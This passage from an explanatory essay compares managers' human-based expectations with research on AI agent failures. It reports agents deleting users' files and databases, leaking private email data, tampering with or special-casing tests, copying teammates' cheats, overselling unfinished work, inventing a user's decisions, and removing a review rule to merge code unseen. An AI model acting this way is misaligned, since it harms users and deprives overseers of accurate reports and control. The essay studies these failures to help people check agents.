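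Another agent, Jarvis, responded more to the wording of a request than to what it would reveal. It managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted an invented man's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number from one of the emails, but when asked to forward the whole message, it sent the email with nothing blacked out. Employees also forward long emails without noticing what is further down, but one who had just refused to give out a number from that email would be much less likely to do so.

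Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model that newer ones have surpassed. On the other hand, the study found that the agents rarely took the initiative when left to themselves, and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. But they did not reliably ask when it mattered, or ask the person entitled to answer.

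### 3,607 complaints

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 stories like these, which users posted on GitHub (where programmers report faults) and two discussion forums. A language model sorted them into categories, and each story can be in more than one.

| Category | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% | 1,566 |
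| Other misalignment | 43.1% | 1,555 |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% | 622 |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% | 217 |
| Test tampering | 1.2% | 45 |

Most of the reported harm was slight. The classifier rated 78.8% of the incidents negligible or minor, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, severe.

Nobody has verified these reports, and the shares don't measure how often agents misbehave because the collection, unlike Zhang's study of coding sessions, has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to post about failures that are easy to notice. A user will notice vanished files at once but may never find out that an agent special-cased a test. This bias explains an unknown part of the 35 to 1 ratio of overeagerness reports to test-tampering reports. The large "other" category suggests that the classifier's labels fit many of the stories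 poorly.

The collection shows that overeagerness occurs outside the laboratory and is a common complaint among people who use agents for real work.

### Why understanding a wish is not enough

Current models can usually identify what the user would have wanted. When METR asked, even o3 answered that its plan to cheat was not what the user intended. Given the log of the December 2025 deletion, Claude identified the error in the command and called it catastrophic. It is hard to explain why a model that can judge an action so well afterwards doesn't judge it before acting.

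Sometimes an agent understands that it shouldn't delete a colleague's file but can't tell from the request that a colleague is using this one. Checking would take an extra step that the request doesn't prompt. In other cases, an agent gives a subagent a path and an order to delete it without passing on what the user cares about, and the subagent has no other way to find out. In the $HOME deletions, according to OpenAI, the model was not trying to delete the user's files.

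Training can also reward carelessness. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay by the people who made the collection of the same name, argues that models have learned that finishing a task earns more reward, on balance, than respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone. The essay offers no experiment to support this, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

Suppose that agents in training have to free disk space. Quick attempts succeed 95% of the time. Careful attempts, which check who uses each file, succeed 80% of the time because some of them run out of steps. If the score depends only on the space, training favours the quick attempts. Now suppose that the score falls to zero whenever the grader detects damage, and that this happens in a share h of the quick attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The careful method earns more on average only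 if

0.95 × (1 − h) < 0.80

which requires h to be more than about 16%. A method that visibly wrecked something in one task out of ten would still come out ahead. No employer would put up with that from a person, but an employer weighs the damage against the value of the task, while this score counts a wrecked file as no worse than an unfinished job. A larger penalty for damage would change the result, provided that the grader can see the damage.

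The essay calls all of these failures reward hacking, but that stretches the term because a mistaken $HOME doesn't satisfy any grader. Its own classifier put only 6.0% of the reports in that category.

The newest models show that agents can more often act on what they understand. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The tracker doesn't show what Anthropic changed between them.

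### Working to rule

Employees sometimes follow instructions to the letter on purpose. In a work-to-rule, staff who want better pay or conditions do precisely what the rulebook requires and nothing more. In the summer of 1968, members of a new union of American air traffic controllers began keeping aircraft exactly as far apart as the regulations required. This caused long delays because busy airports had come to depend on the controllers' willingness to use their judgement instead.

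The protest works only because the controllers know what everyone wants from them and are withholding it. They will go back to using their judgement once their demand is met. A manager who received such literal work from an employee would therefore ask what the grievance was. Asking an agent would not help, because it has no demand to meet, and it may have taken one request literally after interpreting the previous one far too loosely.

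An agent is more like a new employee than an experienced one. New employees don't know which files matter or who owns them, and they make mistakes that look foolish to everyone else. But they generally know that they are new. They ask more questions than their colleagues, partly because they are afraid of breaking something, and if they delete the wrong file, they stay careful long afterward. An agent may not remember the deletion in its next session.

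An employee would gain little by deleting a colleague's file to make room, perhaps an hour, and nothing by starting a cleanup nobody wanted. They would risk an unpleasant conversation over the file and possibly their job over a lost database. An agent has neither to fear, which probably matters more here than it does for cheating on tests, because fear of blame is much of what makes people stop before a step they can't undo.

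An agent's good work so far is a poor guide to whether it will cause damage. Kudish's agent had just completed its task correctly, and Lemkin had been working with his for days. A manager would consider an employee before their permissions, but an agent's access is a better guide than its past work. OpenAI traced most of the deletions to sessions with full access and no protection, a setting that a manager could have checked beforehand.

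Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models this instruction on 23 hacking exercises. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned, but this could be chance, because each model attempted each exercise only about once per prompt. The remaining cheating shifted away from searching the web and towards probing the systems that ran the test.

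A ban, like a request, leaves things out. If someone who has lost a database forbids the next agent to touch databases, it may delete the backups instead. Lemkin's instruction did cover what happened to him, but it still failed. Replit and OpenAI later took measures that depend less on wording. These were a separate database for the agent to work on and settings that keep it from reaching the rest of the machine. GitLab's customers got most of their data back because an engineer happened to make a copy about six hours before the accident.

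## How well expectations drawn from people predict AI agents

Anyone who gives an agent a job is predicting how well the agent will do it. Researchers have tested how people make such predictions, mostly about whether answers will be correct rather than about misconduct. The results are still relevant to managers' intuitions, because a manager decides which jobs to hand over before worrying about how an agent might cheat at them.

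### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to get a particular question right. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and keeping track of football players who swap positions.

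For most random pairs of questions, people kept their first estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When people did change their minds, a program could predict the changes fairly well from the text of the questions. People changed their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People's sensible guesses could still be wrong. After seeing Llama 2 70B calculate an economic quantity, people grew more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. After seeing it track the players correctly in one problem, they expected it to solve an almost identical one, but it failed.

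Expectations drawn from people can make a more capable model give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. People see that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so they use it only for that, and it is always right. When they see the second model solve multivariable problems, they trust it with all of mathematics. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

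The cost of a mistake also matters. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α, it pays to use a model that is right with probability b when

b > α × (1 − b), or b > α / (1 + α)

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their answers, with each wrong answer weighted by α. With α = 1, the user needs to be more than 50% sure of an answer before relying on it, and with α = 99, more than 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at the 99% threshold, because people became too confident in it. This reversal is suggestive at most, because the worst score was 0.379 and the best 0.392, and the expectations came from a program that imitated the survey's participants.

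### Judging AI by what people find hard

Someone who can solve a hard maths problem can probably solve easy ones, so failing an easy one suggests that a person is weak at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason this way about AI. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but how hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

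Researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict another person's. Both groups expected fewer right answers on problems people find hard, but the expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. ChatGPT's actual results didn't justify expecting it to do worse on hard problems or losing more confidence in it after it failed an easy one.

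In another experiment, 117 participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would succeed 72% of the time on average, compared with 66% for always choosing the AI.

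At the end, each participant chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. When the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 34% chose it for everything and 55% chose the best combination. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best combination. Among people, whoever is better at the hard problems is nearly always better at the easy ones too, and a human-like presentation seems to encourage participants to assume the same of an AI. A firm that gives its agent a name and a friendly manner may make the agent's weaknesses harder to see.

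Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A bizarre mistake can be poor evidence of an AI tool's overall quality, even though it would be alarming in an employee.

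*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

The newest experiments complicate this account. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use the tool, which could earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But they were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

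Anthis and colleagues had expected the easy errors to do more harm. They suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a person's if they can see what the pattern is. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. The diagrams in the study had a simple pattern that participants could learn in a few minutes, but an agent's office work rarely does.

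People expect different things from an AI than from a clever colleague. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected help from an AI to speed up 18 tasks, but help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only 5. They also misjudged how much time the AI would save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected to use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort. A manager can therefore misjudge how much staff will rely on an agent, as well as the agent itself.

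### Easy questions in November 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are old, and their particular mistakes are little guide to those of current models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether uneven errors persist. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

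The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. Random errors account for some of that drop, since a model that makes them 3% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The errors again cluster, contrary to Schneier and Sanders's view, and they do so where a manager wouldn't look, because an employee who can prove theorems can also count mugs.

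Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had failed in earlier testing, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People also make mistakes. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested.

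### Agents that see a colleague cheat

Human psychology does better at predicting how agents affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents got programming problems from ImpossibleBench, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

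Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a file that contained their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% when the file contained no accepted cheats to 86% with one and 94% with three.

Theories of group norms predict this. People take their cues from what others do and what the group seems to approve, even when a written rule says otherwise. In a Dutch field experiment published in 2008, 33% of cyclists littered in an alley when its walls were clean, but 69% did when the walls had graffiti beside a sign prohibiting it. A manager who knew this research would have predicted the direction of Vaid's result, though probably not its size.

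Objections also reduced cheating. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a single cheater when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch similarly found that people often agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer, but did so much less often when one other person dissented.

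The warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After it had, 82% of the warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Employees would also find it harder to object to a practice management had already approved.

Other results are harder to predict from human psychology:

- **Rejection protected poorly.** In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat on file cheated themselves, although a colleague's failure would normally serve as a warning.
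- **One sentence was enough to start it.** Some agents working alone read that the system would label code accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of these, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. The sentence did not lift the ban.
- **The habit depended on the conversation.** After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%.
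- **One model never joined in.** Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The third result is consistent with how the agent loop works, since a fresh agent starts with a new history. A manager would expect an employee to carry a bad habit from one project to the next, but most of the agent's habit did not carry over to a new conversation.

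The same Claude model did cheat in some of Gray Swan's runs, so its record does not mean it would never cheat elsewhere. Vaid also notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. People differ in how readily they follow a group, but a manager would be surprised if almost everyone in one set of recruits cheated and everyone in another refused.

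### Permission or a working method

Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spread. An accepted cheat may show the agent that cheating is allowed. It may also show the agent how to pass the faulty test, which every correct program fails.

The labels are the best evidence that agents copied the cheat because they took its acceptance as permission. When a line in the file reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, even though the code was unchanged and just as easy to copy. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, although such reasoning can leave out the actual causes of a model's behaviour.

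Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside a small open model, using a measure set to 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when someone told it that cheating was allowed. The measure averaged 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. The uncertainty ranges for these averages overlap, so the result adds little to the experiments with labels.

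The 68% who still copied after the audit are evidence that seeing the method itself leads agents to copy it. An experiment with lone agents also supports this. Cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60 when the agents saw a working cheat with no author given, and describing the code as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. Language models readily continue patterns in their input, whether or not anyone has endorsed them.

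Neither explanation accounts for all the results. The sentence about acceptance led agents to cheat without giving them any code to copy, so they didn't need a method, and the rejected cheats spread without permission. Agents also cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, at a rate of 14%, compared with 0% when the file was empty, even though they had seen neither an approved cheat nor a method.

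All the tasks were of one kind, and most of the experiments used one model and a first cheat that Vaid had planted. No people took part, so the comparison with humans relies on older studies of quite different behaviour. The practical advice is still sound for both people and AI agents. A firm should check work properly before marking it accepted, and a warning should reach the team before then.

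### Apparent-success-seeking

Norms explain how cheating spreads, but not why an agent working alone would hide a shortcut or falsely claim to have finished. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that several such failures form one tendency, which he called apparent-success-seeking. AI models make their work look better than it is by overselling it, playing down problems, cheating on hard tasks without making this clear, and stopping early while implying that they are done.

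The argument came mainly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. It tended to skip difficult parts whose absence was hard to notice. If an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model might call the missing part future work or cite a time limit that didn't exist, and the reviewer often accepted the excuse.

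On this account, the cause is probably reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where an answer that looks complete can score as well as one that is complete. The tendency is probably a collection of habits that all happened to score well in training, close to the patchwork that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Greenblatt doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

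Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest", but warns that traits that go together in people may not go together in AI. For example, a colleague who routinely faked work would probably lie when confronted, but when Greenblatt asked the model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not.

Greenblatt is one researcher describing unusually difficult work, and he expects people who closely supervise ordinary programming to see much less of the problem. He gave a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, with the easily noticed parts improving first. The low cheating rates of the newest models in Gray Swan's tests fit that forecast. They are weaker evidence about the work that concerned him most, where even experts often disagree about the right answer.

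### False reports in real coding sessions

Greenblatt's account prompted Zhang's study of real coding sessions. The sessions came from the researchers' own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions recorded by open-source developers.

Zhang's study defined overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported, when an accurate report would have been easy. Claude Opus 5 judged every session against written criteria, rating it severe if the conduct was blatant or the consequences serious. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe rating. The rates of about 2% mentioned earlier were 1.8% for severe overselling and 1.9% for severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission.

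In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about product decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved the choices as the user's decisions. When the user asked why nobody had asked them anything, the agent admitted that it had made everything up. An employee might invent survey answers to avoid work, but would be unlikely to present them to the person they had failed to interview.

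Another agent removed the rule that someone had to review its code, added the code to the main version of the project and then restored the rule. This looks much more like a dishonest employee hiding what they did.

The 2% rates probably miss many cases. The researchers didn't measure laziness, because showing that an agent left something out requires checking the whole session, and many sessions had no review process to evade. However, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules. Open-source developers may also use agents differently from company staff.

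We can't tell from these rates whether overselling and evading checks have a common cause. If apparent-success-seeking is one tendency, models that oversell more should also evade checks more when they do the same work. But the models in these sessions did different work, so comparing them would not settle the question.

### Whether to describe agents by motives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour. A person playing chess against a computer can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. If the computer has a fault, the assumption fails, and only someone who knows how the machine works can predict what it will do.

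One view of AI agents follows Dennett's advice for chess computers, which is to predict their moves by assuming they want to win. On this view, managers predicted agents' behavior badly because they assumed the wrong motives, such as money or fear of dismissal, and would do better to assume that an agent wants its work to look successful. That assumption correctly predicts that agents will neglect what is hard to check, special-case a test they can't pass honestly and write reports that please a hurried reader. It is also easy for managers to remember.

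The opposing view, closer to Turner's, is that such descriptions mislead because the causes of the behavior lie in training. The experiments with inoculation prompting showed that two models can cheat in the same way for different reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Opus admitted its omissions, and o3 explained its cheat in a comment. Someone who thinks of an agent as a person who wants to look good would instead expect it to lie when questioned, hide its tricks and be dishonest in everything.

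After the fact, a desire to appear successful can also seem to explain almost any failure that an agent reported as a success. Predicting an agent's behavior in advance is a fairer test. Anyone who assumed that all agents seek apparent success would have expected Claude Opus 5.5 to copy an accepted cheat, but it never did.

Predicting an agent's behavior from its training also has a weakness, because a manager usually can't see that training. Even OpenAI didn't find the reward that led its models to mention goblins until they had started doing it. The table compares what the two approaches can explain.

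| Failure | What a wish to look successful explains | What only training or design explains |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing tests | Cheating when honest work can't pass | Why a ban stops one model and not another |
| Searching for answers | Searching when a task is too hard | Why some agents attacked a company for no gain in score |
| Pleasing a grader | Self-praise and claims of completeness | Blank answers and goblins |
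| Glitch tokens | Nothing | Which strings a model misreads |
| Triggers | Nothing | Which inputs change the behaviour, and how |
| Damage from what a request left out | Skipped checks and false reports | Slips such as deleting the wrong folder |

Attributing a human motive to an agent predicts its behavior best where training rewarded visible success on similar tasks, because the motive summarizes what training probably did. It doesn't help predict failures caused by glitch tokens and triggers, which are the hardest cases. A manager can use the motive to decide where to check an agent's work, but not to infer what else the agent might do.

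### What a manager could ask instead

The four questions about gain, risk, warning signs and instructions suit people because people have something to gain and lose. Three others fit the causes of agents' failures better:

1. What did training reward?
2. What inputs has the agent never met?
3. What does the instruction leave out?

A customer can seldom find out exactly what an agent's training rewarded, but can make a good guess. Training can reward only what a grader can detect, so the risk is greatest in the parts of a job that neither a test nor a quick reader would notice. The agent that claimed to have checked 80 files produced a report, and someone reading it could easily miss the files the agent never opened. A manager could have compared the report with the harness's record of which files were opened. Asking the agent whether everything is done is also worth trying, since it worked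 for Greenblatt, though AISI's models often defended what they had done.

A manager can check how an agent handles unfamiliar inputs by trying it on the firm's own material before relying on it. For example, the manager can have it repeat the names of suppliers and customers to catch any it misreads. Running the same task for several invented clients, as CrowdStrike did, can reveal an accidental trigger. These tests won't find a trigger that an attacker has hidden well, so the firm still needs to limit the agent's access.

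A manager can find what an instruction leaves out by imagining an agent that follows it to the letter and considers nothing else. The manager would then ask whose files are on the disk before telling an agent to free space, or whether the agent may edit the tests before telling it to get them to pass. The most useful details to add are about actions the agent could not undo, such as deleting the only copy of something. Managers already give such details to contractors who don't know a building, for example by telling them which wires are live.
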